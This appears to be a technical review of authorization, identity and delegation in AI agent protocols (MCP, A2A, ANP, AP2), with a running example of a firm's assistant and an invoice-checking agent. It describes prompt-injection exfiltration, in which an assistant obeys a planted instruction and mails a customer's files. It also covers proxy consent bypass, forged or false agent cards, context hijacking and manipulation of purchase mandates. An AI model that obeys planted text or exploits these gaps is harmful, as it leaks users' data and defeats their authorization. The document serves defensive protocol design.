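Xu also gave six leading AI models a choice of sufficient grants, some minimal and some larger, and told them to choose the one with the least extra authority. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1%, another option was at least as safe as the one they picked on all four of Xu's measures of risk. In MCP the model often doesn't make this choice, because the server's challenge names the scopes. The consent page then shows the employee the server's choice without mentioning any alternative. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

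Xu's results on accumulation are more reassuring. Across 23,448 synthetic workflows of two to eight operations, each within one Google service, a program that took the narrowest sufficient scope at each step ended with the smallest grant for the whole job in at least 98.8% of cases. Asking for permissions one at a time therefore adds little unnecessary access within a single job, at least with scopes as fine as Google's. The test didn't cover an assistant that keeps its permissions as it moves between unrelated jobs, which is where the union rule widens access most.

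### Proxy servers and the missing consent

Accumulated permissions at least have an employee's approval, but the official guidance describes an arrangement in which a client can gain access that nobody approved for it.

An MCP proxy server connects clients to another company's service. Suppose the firm's mail server is a proxy for an outside mail provider. The mail server uses one fixed client ID with the provider, whichever assistant is calling. When the employee first connects, the provider shows a consent page, then sets a browser cookie so that it can skip the page next time. The cookie records consent for the mail server's ID and contains nothing about the assistant.

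Suppose another client registers with the mail server through dynamic registration. If the mail server forwards that client's login request without asking the employee anything, the provider finds the cookie from the employee's earlier approval of the assistant and skips its own consent page. An attacker who registered the client and persuaded the employee to open a link could then reach the employee's mail.

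The mail server is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, since it uses authority that the employee gave it on behalf of someone who has none. Scope and audience checks don't catch this, because the attacker obtains a token that the authorization server issued for the right server, with permissions the employee had allowed.

The proxy can prevent this by obtaining consent for each client separately. It must keep a record of the client IDs each user has approved, and check that record before forwarding a login request to the provider. If the client isn't on the record, the proxy must show its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions it is requesting at the provider and the address that will receive the result. If the proxy stores the decision in a cookie, the cookie must be tied to that client, because a cookie that records only that the user has consented would recreate the problem.

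Dynamic registration is now deprecated, but the attack still applies to some proxies, according to Model Context Protocol. Zhou and colleagues found related faults where one login leads into another. Of their 119 servers, 12 enforced PKCE, which protects authorization codes, on the assistant's login but omitted it from their own request to the outside service. Seven accepted a return address embedded in data that passed through the second login but did not check whether anyone had altered it. Zhou and colleagues attribute such faults to the difficulty of coordinating systems run by different organisations.

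### What scopes leave out

None of these repairs would have stopped the assistant in the running example from mailing the customer's folder to a stranger after it read a planted instruction. The assistant had the "files:read" scope at the file server and "mail:send" at the mail server, and each token had the correct audience, so both calls passed every test in this section.

A scope does not specify the purpose of access. The scope "files:read", for example, lets an agent read a folder whether it will summarise the contents or give them away. An ordinary scope also does not specify a tool's arguments, the values passed as its inputs. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can ask the user to approve transfers, but its scope contains neither the amount nor the recipient's name. When the researchers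 simulated calls that used the same tool but changed the amount or the recipient, every call passed the scope check.

MCP allows finer scopes, since a server may work out the required scopes from the arguments of a request. The file server could therefore require a special permission for signed contracts. This works for a few stable categories but not for every combination. A firm with 400 customers would need 160,000 scopes to have one for each pairing of a customer's folder with a customer's address. A scope also can't specify a value that doesn't exist when the user grants the permission. If the instruction is to pay a quarter of a bank balance, nobody knows the amount until the agent has looked up the balance.

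An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry structured details such as an amount and a recipient. Sharma and colleagues object that each call would then need its own authorization, so the user would again have to approve every step. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) raises the further difficulty that a permitted call may return a new resource, such as access to another account, that the original grant did not cover.

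Scopes also don't limit how permissions are combined. The NSA describes a case involving the MCP server for GitHub, where programmers store code. Users gave the server blanket access, so its tools could read private repositories and write to public ones. A malicious or compromised tool could therefore copy private material into a public repository. Permissions for individual repositories would have helped, because few tasks need to read a private repository and write to a public one. Such narrow permissions help the firm less, because its employees need to read customers' files and send mail, sometimes in the same minute. Separate audiences don't help either, because they keep the two tokens apart but don't stop the host from carrying the folder's text from one server to the other.

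### Whether server policy or the runtime can fill the gap

A common reply is that this expects too much of scopes. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that a scope records approval for a static kind of action, and that the server holding the data still makes the actual decision. MCP's guidance supports this in part, since it lists relying on a token's scopes without any further check at the server as a common mistake. On this view, the server's own policy or the runtime, the software that carries out the agent's calls, should handle purpose, arguments and combinations.

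In the running example, the file server's policy gives the firm limited protection. The server can check that the employee works with this customer. The employee does, so the server returns the folder, but it cannot determine where the text will go next.

The mail server could also refuse to send attachments to any outside address that isn't in the firm's customer records, which would have stopped the leak. But that rule would also stop an employee from sending a brochure to a new prospect, so the firm would need exceptions and someone to approve them. The NSA recommends checking the arguments of every call and filtering what leaves the network, including with software that recognises sensitive data. Such a filter could recognise the customer's details in the attachment, but it would find the same details in a legitimate message to that customer, so it would still have to check the recipient.

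In the example, only the host handles both calls. It could apply a narrower rule, that text from a customer's folder may go only to that customer. Sharma and colleagues cite two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, that restrict data flow in roughly this way. The host would have to track where each piece of text came from, even after the model had rewritten it. Neither server could verify that the host had applied the rule, and a different assistant connected to the same two servers might not apply it.

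Sharma and colleagues also argue that a general policy can't replace authorization for a specific task. For example, a $500 spending limit doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100. Their system, PAuth, gives the user's task to every server involved. Each server uses a language model once to work out which calls the task implies, then checks incoming calls against those. Values from other servers arrive with a signature that shows how they were produced. In their tests, PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 calls that departed from the task. If the employee had asked only for a summary of the contract, the task would have implied no call to the mail server, which would have asked the employee before sending anything.

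This approach comes closest to what the example needs, but every server must take part, see the employee's request and interpret it correctly. The tests also relied on the assumption that requests were unambiguous. The firm could add a rule about recipients to its mail server much sooner.

The reply is therefore right that the missing checks belong at the mail server or in the host. A rule in either place would have stopped the leak, while a scope could have stopped it only by withholding mail altogether. But withholding mail is practical for part of the day. An assistant that has only "files:read" while it summarises a contract can't send the folder to anyone. If it had to request "mail:send", the employee would see a page asking for permission to send mail during a task that didn't involve any, and might well refuse. Clients keep the permissions they obtain, so that page won't appear once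 the assistant has sent its first legitimate message.

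## Agent Cards: what an agent declares about itself

The firm chose its file server and mail server, and its own login service issues the tokens for them. The invoice checker belongs to another company, and the assistant first reads about it in an Agent Card that that company wrote. The card is a file in JSON, a text format of named fields that programs can read. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every A2A server to make a card available.

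### What a card contains

| Part of the card | What the invoice checker's card might contain | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description and version | "Invoice Checker", a sentence about its purpose, "2.1" | Yes |
| Interfaces | One or more web addresses, each with its message format and A2A version | Yes |
| Capabilities | Whether the agent can stream progress or send notifications | Yes |
| Input and output formats | PDF in, structured data out | Yes |
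| Skills | "Checks supplier invoices against current tax rules" | Yes |
| Provider | The company's name and website | No |
| Login schemes and requirements | OAuth, with the scopes a caller needs | No |
| Signatures | A digital signature made with the company's key | No |

The provider's name and the signature would help the firm most in deciding whether to believe the rest, but both are optional.

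Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and keywords, and may include example requests. The specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept". It requires the address and message format in each interface entry to be accurate, but has no such requirement for skills.

### Where a client finds a card

A client can look for the card in a file called agent-card.json at a fixed location on the company's web domain. It can also search a registry of agents, or the firm can enter the card's details by hand. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* recommends manual configuration for known, stable relationships, though the firm may have to update its settings when the card changes. Manual configuration would suit an invoice checker the firm already has a contract with.

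A company can restrict access to a card that contains information it doesn't want to publish, such as an internal address or a description of a sensitive skill. It can also offer an extended card, with more skills or details, to callers who have logged in.

Clients may keep a copy of a card to avoid fetching it for every task. The server should specify how long a copy stays fresh. If it doesn't, the client may choose a period. A corrected card therefore might not reach every client at once.

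### How a client chooses an agent

An Agent Card lists the agent's interfaces in order of preference, and the client uses the first one it supports. Deciding whether the agent suits the job is harder, because A2A doesn't define what skills mean. A skill described as "checks invoices" could involve adding up the lines or applying the tax law of twelve countries. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0* that matching a task to an agent still requires either a call to a language model or a routing table that the developer writes.

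A2A has no standard registry, so a firm with many agents has to build or buy an index. Google's registry, for example, checks each uploaded card against the A2A specification and makes its skills searchable by keyword, according to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*. This check detects a missing field, but not a false skill description in the correct format.

Many published cards fail even on format. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, from the programming interface directory APIs.io, reports finding cards from 421 providers, of which 258 (61%) conformed to A2A 1.0. The fault can be as small as a single omission, as the title of *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026) indicates.

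### Login schemes

An MCP client learns how to log in after a server refuses its first request. An A2A client can read the requirements in the card before it sends anything. The card can name five kinds of login:

- an API key
- standard web authentication, such as a password or an access token in the request's header
- OAuth 2.0
- OpenID Connect
- mutual TLS, in which client and server each present a certificate

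A card can set different requirements for different skills. For example, the invoice checker could let any customer ask which countries it covers, but require an extra scope before it accepts an invoice.

The client obtains the credential outside A2A, in whatever way the scheme provides, and sends it with every request. A2A is less strict than MCP about how the client obtains it. MCP's OAuth flow requires PKCE, while the A2A specification recommends it for all clients. A card can declare PKCE compulsory, but that field is optional. The card format also still supports a deprecated OAuth flow in which the user gives the client a password.

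### Four claims a card might support

A firm could take a card to show that a particular company published it, that nobody has altered it, that the assistant may use the agent, or that the agent can do what the card describes, but each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | What the card offers | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| This company published the card | A provider name, which anyone could type, and perhaps a signature | A valid signature from a key that the firm already connects with the company |
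| Nobody has altered the card | Perhaps a signature | Checking the signature with that key |
| The assistant may use the agent | The login schemes | The remote agent's decision on each request |
| The agent can do what the card describes | The skill descriptions | Evidence from outside the card, such as a trial |

The card specifies how the assistant logs in, but not whether the remote agent will accept its requests. The remote agent must authenticate every request and then applies its own policy, which may depend on the skill, the data or the token's scopes. A2A leaves the content of that policy to whoever runs the agent.

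### How card signing works

When the assistant fetches a card from the company's own domain over an encrypted connection, the web certificate already shows which domain it has reached. A signature is more useful if the card came from a registry or a stored copy. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent framework AG2, explains that without a signature, someone can substitute a card that directs calls to another host, removes a login requirement or advertises skills the real agent lacks.

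A2A had a place for signatures from version 0.3. Version 1.0 specified exactly how to make and check them, according to Ghumare. The main difficulty is that two programs can write the same card with its fields in a different order or with different spacing. A signature covers exact bytes, so these harmless differences would make it fail. Before signing, the company therefore converts the card to a canonical form, with the fields sorted and unnecessary spaces removed. It leaves out the signatures field, because a signature can't cover itself.

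Write c for the card without its signatures, J(c) for the canonical form, h for a short header that names the key and the algorithm, and B for a standard text encoding. The company uses its private key to compute

σ = Sign(private key, B(h) + "." + B(J(c))).

The assistant rebuilds J(c) from the card it received and checks the signature σ with the company's public key. If someone has changed the agent's address, J(c) will differ and the check will fail.

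A client needs the whole card to verify its signature, but some systems store only part of the card. The record in Google Cloud's *AgentCard* contains the name, description, interfaces, version and skills, but not login schemes or signatures. A client that has only this record would have to fetch the full card to verify the original signature.

### The source of the verifying key

A valid signature proves only that the holder of a particular private key signed the card. To connect that key with the company, the assistant needs to get the public key from a trustworthy source. The signature's header may give a web address for the public key, but the author of a false card could supply their own address and sign the card with the matching private key. The false card would then pass the check.

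The firm can avoid this by keeping its own list of keys for companies it knows, or by accepting keys only from a domain it already associates with the company. The specification lets clients keep such a list but doesn't require one. It also doesn't require the key's address to be on the provider's domain.

Even if the key is the right one, the firm still has to decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind it. Ghumare advises developers to make that decision separately, after verifying the signature.

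Signing is optional. The specification says cards "may" carry signatures and clients "should" verify at least one before trusting a card. Elsewhere it says to verify signatures "when present", which a developer could read as permission to accept unsigned cards. A client that accepts unsigned cards has no protection against an unsigned substitute.

In AG2, signing cards and verifying them are separate settings, and a developer has to turn each on. The invoice company might therefore sign every card it publishes while none of its customers verify them. The official Python and JavaScript libraries include functions for both steps, so neither takes much work. Ghumare recommends making client-side verification the first security measure, because an unverified card is "a URL a stranger chose for you".

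The APIs.io count doesn't indicate how common signing is, since an unsigned card can conform fully to A2A 1.0.

### Decentralised identifiers in ANP

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) connects identity and key more closely. An agent's decentralised identifier leads to a document containing its public keys, so a client that knows the right identifier can find the right key without relying on an address in a separate signature. The agent proves its identity by signing with the matching private key. Callers can prove their identity the same way, so an agent can recognise a caller that has never registered with it. An A2A card, by contrast, describes only the agent that receives the work, and the caller identifies itself through one of the card's login schemes.

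ANP's web-based method keeps the document with the keys on a web server, so trust still depends on control of a domain, much as it does for MCP's client metadata documents. The firm also needs some way to learn the right identifier. Neither an identifier nor a signature is evidence that the agent applies current tax rules.

### A2ABreak: looking for missing rules

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the A2A 1.0 specification for attacks that its rules fail to prevent. Its tool, A2ABreak, uses language models for most of the reading and analysis, with human checks between stages.

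1. The models read the specification twice, once for definitions and once for rules containing words such as "must" or "should". After merging the results and checking them against the text, the researchers had 929 statements.
2. From these they built a finite-state machine, a map of the states an exchange can be in and the events that move it from one to another. One such event moves a task from "working" to "waiting for authorization". Only 283 statements helped to define states or moves. The finished model had 37 states and 76 transitions.
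3. The models searched this map for ways to defeat one of the specification's stated security goals without breaking a rule. Five runs produced 17 distinct candidates, and an automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers then reviewed the other 16. They removed one duplicate and four false positives, which existing rules already prevented, and kept 11 findings.

The researchers report a precision of 73.3%, which is 11 of the 15 candidates left after removing the duplicate. They also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision P with recall R, the share of real flaws that the tool found:

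F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With a precision of 0.733, an F1 of 0.846 requires a recall of 1. Recall can be perfect here only if the evaluation counted just the real flaws among the tool's own candidates, so the score doesn't measure how many flaws the tool missed.

For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked it for attacks. All nine attacks it proposed over two runs failed the same verification, mainly because existing rules prohibited them. This suggests that the map helped, at least with that model. Stronger models released since then might do better without it.

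### The assumption of full compliance

A2ABreak assumes that every party follows all the "must" and "should" rules and turns on every optional safeguard, including card signing. It also assumes that the attacker has a valid login and sends only messages that A2A allows. A developer's failure to sign a card therefore can't count as a finding. If an attack is still possible under these conditions, stricter compliance with the existing specification won't stop it.

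The assumption also limits the results. Lotfi and colleagues analysed a document and didn't attack running agents. Real agents may have protections that A2A doesn't require, and many will lack some that it does. The 11 findings therefore aren't an estimate of how vulnerable deployed agents are.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Unverified skill claims; a gap in trust for signing keys |
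| Starting a task | One client entering another client's context |
| Carrying out a task | Updates leaking after access ends; no integrity check for results sent in pieces; conflicts between simultaneous requests; unverified addresses for notifications |
| Pausing for input or authorization | Permissions growing during a task; identity lost between agents; agents waiting on one another in a circle; no time limit on a pause |

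The researchers used formal verification tools to check three of these gaps: skill claims, shared contexts and identity lost between agents. Each formal model included A2A's existing protections and still allowed the failure, which disappeared when they added their proposed rule. This is good evidence that the gaps follow from the rules as modelled. The evidence for the other eight is the review by three members of the team that built the tool.

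### Unverified skill claims

A2A has no procedure for testing or certifying the skills an agent declares. Suppose a stranger publishes an agent whose card advertises expert invoice checks, and the assistant selects it because the description fits the task. The assistant logs in and sends the invoice. The agent copies the firm's data and returns an invented list of discrepancies. Neither side has broken an A2A rule, so no error appears.

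Signing the card wouldn't help, because the stranger really did publish it. If the assistant then passes the invented list to another agent, that agent may treat it as a genuine result.

A skill claim can also be false by mistake, as with the company whose tax rules are out of date. The firm's data would be safer than with a dishonest company, but the assistant would still rely on a wrong answer.

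### Third-party attestation

Lotfi and colleagues propose that an outside attester vouch for a skill by signing a statement that ties the skill to the agent's identity, its signing key and a period of validity. The agent's owner could attach this statement to the skill in the card. Before delegating a sensitive task, a client would have to verify the statement with a key from its own list of trusted attesters. The client couldn't use a key address from the card, which avoids the problem with ordinary card signatures.

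This would let the firm rely on an auditor, who would have a reputation to lose, instead of the invoice company's own claims. It could also stop the assistant from sending an invoice to an unknown agent whose only qualification is a well-written description.

The researchers acknowledge that the proposal doesn't cover what the agent does at run time. If an auditor tests the invoice checker in January and its owner replaces the underlying language model in February, the attestation could remain valid, because the agent's version isn't among the items that the statement ties together. A dishonest owner could also behave well during the test and copy data afterwards.

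A more basic difficulty is deciding what to test. A2A does not define what skills mean, so two auditors could certify "checks invoices" after very different tests. An attestation would be most useful in a field that already has an agreed standard, such as the tax rules of one country.

*OpenA2A AIP* (Fane, 2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, instead describes a trust score based on an agent's behaviour and origin. The agent can't supply these inputs itself, but it can carry the score in a signed credential. A record of past behaviour may reveal a decline that a one-time test would miss. But a new agent has little record to judge, and an agent that handled past invoices well may still get the next one wrong.

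### Whether this is a flaw in A2A

A2A's designers deliberately left much of this to implementers. The specification treats agents as ordinary business applications that rely on established web security, and lets each agent define its own authorization policy. Agents can also work together without revealing their internal methods, which protects trade secrets but makes their skills harder to inspect. On this view, a protocol should carry a skill description reliably, while contracts, audits and trials establish whether the description is true. As a trial, the firm could send the invoice checker old invoices with known errors.

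Lotfi and colleagues apply a stricter test in A2ABreak. Vaguely leaving a matter to implementers doesn't count as intentionally excluding it, so the missing mechanism can still be a vulnerability. Someone who thinks such matters belong outside the protocol could accept the analysis but not call the gap a vulnerability.

The designers have a strong case on skill claims, because no message format can make a description true. But their approach works best when the firm has time to investigate an agent before using it. A2A is also meant to let agents find one another dynamically, and an assistant that selects a stranger's agent mid-task has no contract or trial to rely on. A standard place for attestations would help in such cases, even if A2A never decided who should issue them. Until clients can check such evidence, the firm would be safer letting its assistant choose only from agents that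 someone has approved.

The researchers reported the two findings they considered most severe, on shared contexts and lost identity, to A2A's maintainers. They write that the project's Technical Steering Committee responded and is working with them on changes to the specification. That report didn't cover skill claims, and the researchers found no planned mechanism for verifying them in version 1.0. They suggest introducing attestation through A2A's existing extension system, so companies could try it before it became part of the core protocol.

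## Delegation: whose authority applies further down the chain

Delegation means acting, or having another party act, on authority received from a third party. When the assistant sends a supplier's invoice to the outside checker, it acts for an employee the checker has never dealt with. The checker may then call its own tools or agents. Two other arrangements can look much like delegation from outside.

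In impersonation, an agent signs in as the employee using it, and the server can't distinguish between them. In delegation, the server can identify both the agent and the employee, so it can refuse the agent something it would let the employee do. An agent can also act without a user, under permissions from its operator, as a nightly backup program does.

U is the set of operations the employee may perform, G is the set the agent may perform, and D is the part of U that the employee has delegated.

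| Arrangement | Whom the server sees | What it should allow |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | The employee | U |
| Own account | The agent | G |
| Delegation | Both | D ∩ G |

If the employee can approve payments but asked only for an invoice check, D excludes payments. If the firm doesn't let any agent make payments, G excludes them whatever the employee asked for.

### What each party can verify

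Suppose the invoice checker has its own tool, an archive of past invoices that it searches for duplicates. The archive is an MCP server run by the checker's company, and it holds the records of all the company's customers.

1. **Employee to assistant.** The assistant knows from the firm's login service which account signed in.
2. **Assistant to invoice checker.** The checker can verify the credential it receives. If the assistant logs in as itself, the checker learns only that the firm's assistant is calling. If the employee has an account with the checker, the token can identify the employee too. In both cases the request is ordinary text, and the checker can't confirm that the employee asked for it.
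3. **Invoice checker to archive.** The archive can verify that the token belongs to the checker and has the right audience and scopes. The checker may include the firm's name in its search, but the archive has to take its word for it.
4. **The results.** The assistant can confirm that the list of discrepancies came from the checker. It can't confirm that the checker searched the archive at all.

The employee's identity can get lost even if every login in this chain works correctly. The archive should accept only tokens issued for it, so the checker uses a new token, whose issuer may have no information about the employee.

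The employee's limits get lost in the same way. The employee is allowed to handle only one supplier, but the checker's token gives access to every customer's records. Neither MCP nor A2A requires the checker's permissions to stay within the employee's. Anyone who can mislead the checker could then use it as a confused deputy to reach another customer's invoices.

The delegation problem follows from an early design choice. The 2025 A2A specification kept identity information out of A2A messages and left it to the web connection that carries them. That works between two parties, but each connection ends at the next agent, so it doesn't carry the first party's identity to agents further down the chain.

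### Identity lost when a task pauses

The loss matters most when an agent needs a permission it doesn't have. If the checker pauses its task to ask for authorization, the assistant can pause its own task and pass the request on until it reaches the employee.

Lotfi and colleagues' A2ABreak analysis found that no rule requires this request to identify the original user, the chain of agents or the agent that needs the permission. The employee sees a request that seems to come from the assistant, and whoever issues the credential has no more information. A2A has a rule for protecting such credentials, but nobody can enforce it across several hops if the protocol never identifies the agent that should receive them. A dishonest agent in the middle could keep a credential and use it beyond the task.

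Lotfi and colleagues propose that every authorization request include a signed record of the originator and each delegation. The resulting credential should work at only one server and for only one holder. They want these rules in the protocol itself or a standard extension, since one agent that ignores them would break the chain for every agent after it.

A2A also does not define what an approval means. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity services for agents, describes the working draft of the A2A specification that followed version 1.0.1. The draft requires the agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension to define what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. An agent may not assume that an approval for one message covers later messages in the same task.

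An approval is hard to check because an A2A message, unlike an MCP request, has no field for the operation it invokes. The receiving agent has to infer the operation from the text. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. A caller could lie, so the declaration could only narrow the caller's existing permissions. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

### Conversation contexts without an owner

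A2A can group several tasks into one conversation under a context identifier, so the employee can ask a follow-up question without sending the invoice again. The context may accumulate business data and earlier approvals.

Tasks have an access rule. The Agentic AI Foundation notes, for example, that a client requesting a list of tasks should receive only those it is authorized to see. Lotfi and colleagues found no equivalent rule for contexts. An authenticated client can start a new task in another client's context by supplying that context's identifier. The answer may draw on the other client's data, and the new messages may affect the other client's later answers.

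The intruder has to know a valid identifier. If servers generate long random identifiers, guessing one is impractical, and the danger comes mainly from parties that have already seen it, such as another agent in the chain or someone who can read that agent's logs. This protection relies on the secrecy of a value that A2A doesn't treat as a password.

Under the proposed remedy, the server records who created each context and rejects messages from anyone else, unless the owner has agreed to share it. Companies can do this without waiting for a new specification. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, limits conversation memory in its A2A product to the user identity from the login.

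However, an ownership check can only distinguish users who have separate identities. If the invoice checker identifies every employee as "the firm's assistant", all their contexts have the same owner. The check would still keep other firms out, but the assistant would have to stop employees from reaching each other's contexts.

MCP has had a similar omission in its rules for long-running tasks. A proposal required servers to verify, on every task-related request, that the client is allowed to access the task. Mindgard, an AI security company, found that the sentence stating this requirement was missing from the specification published on 28 July 2026.

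### Token exchange

Lotfi and colleagues suggest building the delegation record on OAuth Token Exchange, a 2020 standard that lets a program trade one token for another. In the example, it could work like this:

1. The assistant calls the checker with a token that names the employee as the subject, the person whose authority is in use, and the assistant as the actor.
2. The checker sends that token to an authorization server, together with a credential of its own, and asks for access to the archive.
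3. The authorization server verifies both and decides whether the checker may act for this employee.
4. It issues a token for the archive. The employee is still the subject, the checker is now the actor, and a nested entry names the assistant as the previous actor.

The token exchange standard defines the nested entries in the fourth step, so *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) overstates the problem when it objects that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. But the entries are optional, and an authorization server can omit them and still follow the standard. Under the standard, receivers are also to base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor. The archive could record that the assistant was involved, but it shouldn't refuse the request for that reason.

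AGNTCY gives an illustrative example of a fuller token, which its identity service doesn't issue today. In the example, an engineer named Alex approves the restart of a payments service. The token names Alex, the two agents in the chain, the A2A task, the service and the single action "restart", and it expires half an hour after the task paused. It omits Alex's wider aim, which is free text that a server couldn't check a request against.

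Token exchange requires an authorization server that everyone in the chain trusts. This is easy to arrange inside one company. In the example, the checker's company would have to accept a statement from another firm's login service about an employee, so the two companies would need an agreement first. Token exchange also doesn't guarantee that the new token will have narrower permissions than the original, because the authorization server sets those permissions.

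A July draft from the IETF (2026) describes how agents can use OAuth and a related architecture for identifying programs. It is meant to find gaps before anyone defines new protocols. The transaction tokens described in another draft preserve the record of a call chain, but only within a single trust domain.

### Tokens bound to their holder

An ordinary access token works for whoever has it. A holder-bound token also contains a fingerprint of a public key, f = H(pk), where H is a one-way function. In one common version, the caller sends the public key and a fresh signature with each request. The server accepts the token only if the key hashes to f and the signature is valid, so a copied token is useless without the private key. In another version, the caller proves that it holds the private key while setting up the encrypted connection.

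Holder binding would stop an agent that only relays a credential from using it. But the issuer must know which agent's key to put in the token. If an authorization request doesn't identify the agent that needs the permission, the issuer could bind the token to the intermediary's key. Holder binding therefore depends on the delegation record that A2A lacks.

It also assumes that agents protect their private keys and that servers check the signatures. Even then, the rightful holder can use the token for anything it permits.

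### AIP: permissions that can only shrink

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) lets an agent narrow a token without returning to an authorization server. Prakash calls the token an invocation-bound capability token. For delegation it is a chain of signed blocks, each added by the party passing the authority on. The first block sets the permissions S₀, a spending ceiling b₀ and a maximum number of delegations d. Later blocks must satisfy

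S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ,  b₀ ≥ b₁ ≥ … ≥ bₙ,  n ≤ d.

In Prakash's example, a person's system starts a chain with permission to search and to send email, a spending limit of $5 and an expiry time of 30 minutes. The first agent passes on only the search permission and a $1 limit, with a note that the task concerns climate policy. The second agent presents the chain to a search server, which obtains the first signer's public key, verifies every signature and checks the request against all the limits. If the second agent tried to restore the email permission, the server would reject the token.

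Prakash made 100 attempts to widen a token's authority, and the software rejected all of them. In a broader test of six categories, including expired tokens, altered tokens and excessive delegation, AIP rejected all 100 attempts in each. Plain signed tokens blocked four of the categories but not excessive delegation or blank statements of purpose. Only AIP has rules against these two, so the comparison is weak evidence of how AIP would perform against OAuth with token exchange. AIP would accept a false statement of purpose, because it checks only that the field isn't blank.

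The reported costs are small:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifying a single-hop token | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Added size per delegation | 340–380 bytes |
| Verifying a chain of five delegations | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Added time per MCP call | 0.22 ms for a single-hop token |
| Added time in a two-agent task | 2.35 ms of 2,749 ms (0.086%) |

The last row averages ten runs with a live language model, whose responses accounted for almost all of the time. Prakash ran the tests on one machine, so the timings don't include fetching keys from another company's domain or the effects of heavy use. Still, the results suggest that the cryptography itself wouldn't slow agents down noticeably.

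The spending ceiling applies to each token separately, so an agent with a $1 ceiling could authorize each of three other agents to spend $1. The software running the agents has to add up the total. AIP's first version also relies on tokens expiring within an hour, because it has no working system for revoking them.

Passing on narrower permissions works when the first signer controls the resource. In the invoice example, the archive belongs to the checker's company. The employee never had general access to it, so narrowing the employee's permissions can't produce that access. The checker needs its own permission to search the archive, plus proof that the employee's firm asked about its own records. The archive should allow only what both permit, which is again D ∩ G.

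### InterSAGE: limits set before the first request

An AIP chain starts with a request, but *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting limits before then. The agent's developer signs a maximum set of permissions, the operator can reduce it, and the permissions available at run time must fall within what remains. A later change to the operator's policy couldn't give the invoice checker a capability that its developer had left out.

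InterSAGE also broadens what counts as an agent's identity. Its Agent Identity Card, which is separate from A2A's Agent Card, ties together the developer, the code package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. Each has its own signature, so someone who took over the operator's systems couldn't pass off different code as the developer's package.

Zou and colleagues criticise AIP for enforcing limits by evaluating rules at each call, and argue that limits signed into a credential are harder to weaken by mistake. The difference matters if an operator misconfigures a policy, but less if the receiving server is careless, because both designs rely on that server to check what it receives.

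InterSAGE proposes an architecture and leaves performance tests and detailed cryptographic proofs to later work. It also assumes that companies will issue and recognise several new kinds of credential, and that a protected part of each agent's operating system will sign a record of the agent's actions. AIP has working software, so there is more evidence about its overhead and which violations it catches.

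### AP2: authority for a stated purchase

AP2, the payments protocol, starts from a narrower problem. Its mandates are signed authorizations for a particular purchase, or for any purchase within stated limits. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines one mandate for the goods and another for the payment.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to buy a desk lamp for at most $60 and then logs off.

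1. The assistant drafts two "open" mandates with the price limit and any other conditions.
2. A trusted screen, which a language model may not operate, shows the conditions to the employee and obtains a signature. The mandates include the assistant's public key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The assistant selects a lamp, and the shop signs the final checkout.
4. The assistant signs two "closed" mandates for that checkout. Both contain its hash, H(checkout), so the payment mandate won't work for a different basket.
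5. The shop tests the checkout against the employee's conditions. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, tests the payment mandate before releasing a payment credential. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential is for this checkout.
6. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

If the employee is present, there is no need for open mandates, because the employee approves the final basket directly.

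The mandates cover the price and payee, which the scope for a $100 transfer to Bob left out. Companies separate from the assistant check the mandates, and the specification requires them to use ordinary deterministic code. A deceived assistant therefore couldn't make the shop accept an order for an $80 lamp under a $60 limit.

AP2 doesn't extend this protection along a chain of agents. Delegation from one shopping agent to another is outside the scope of version 0.2. The FIDO Alliance has a separate working group on how users delegate actions to agents.

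Protection against the reuse of mandates is weaker. The specification forbids the assistant to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But AP2 also treats the assistant as a potential attacker, so a rule that depends on the assistant's compliance isn't enough. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes it a security requirement that the companies receiving mandates reject reused ones and enforce any cumulative spending limit.

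### What two analyses of AP2 found

Aviv and colleagues assumed that nobody could forge a signature, then looked for other ways a purchase could go wrong. They listed 48 threats in version 0.2. Eight scored "high" in at least one of five ways of deploying the protocol, assuming no added defences. No complete public deployment was available to test, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight threats on it.

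The main finding is that a valid signature doesn't show that a purchase reflects the user's intent. Product descriptions, messages from other agents and tool results reach the assistant before anyone signs, and AP2 doesn't protect them. If the assistant drafts conditions that are too broad and the employee approves them, every later check will work correctly but still enforce those conditions.

The severity labels are less certain than the finding. For manipulation of what the agent reads before signing, the researchers averaged a protocol severity of 8.3 with an agent-related risk of 6.5, then multiplied by 0.97 because the evidence came from demonstrations:

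(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2.

Scores of 7.0 and above are rated "high". A score half a point lower on one of the ten agent-related factors would have made the result 6.9, or "medium".

Their proposed defences focus on the moment of approval. Text from a shop may state a price, but it shouldn't justify raising the user's limit or removing a restriction. The trusted screen should show the exact maximum and show clearly when a mandate doesn't restrict who gets paid.

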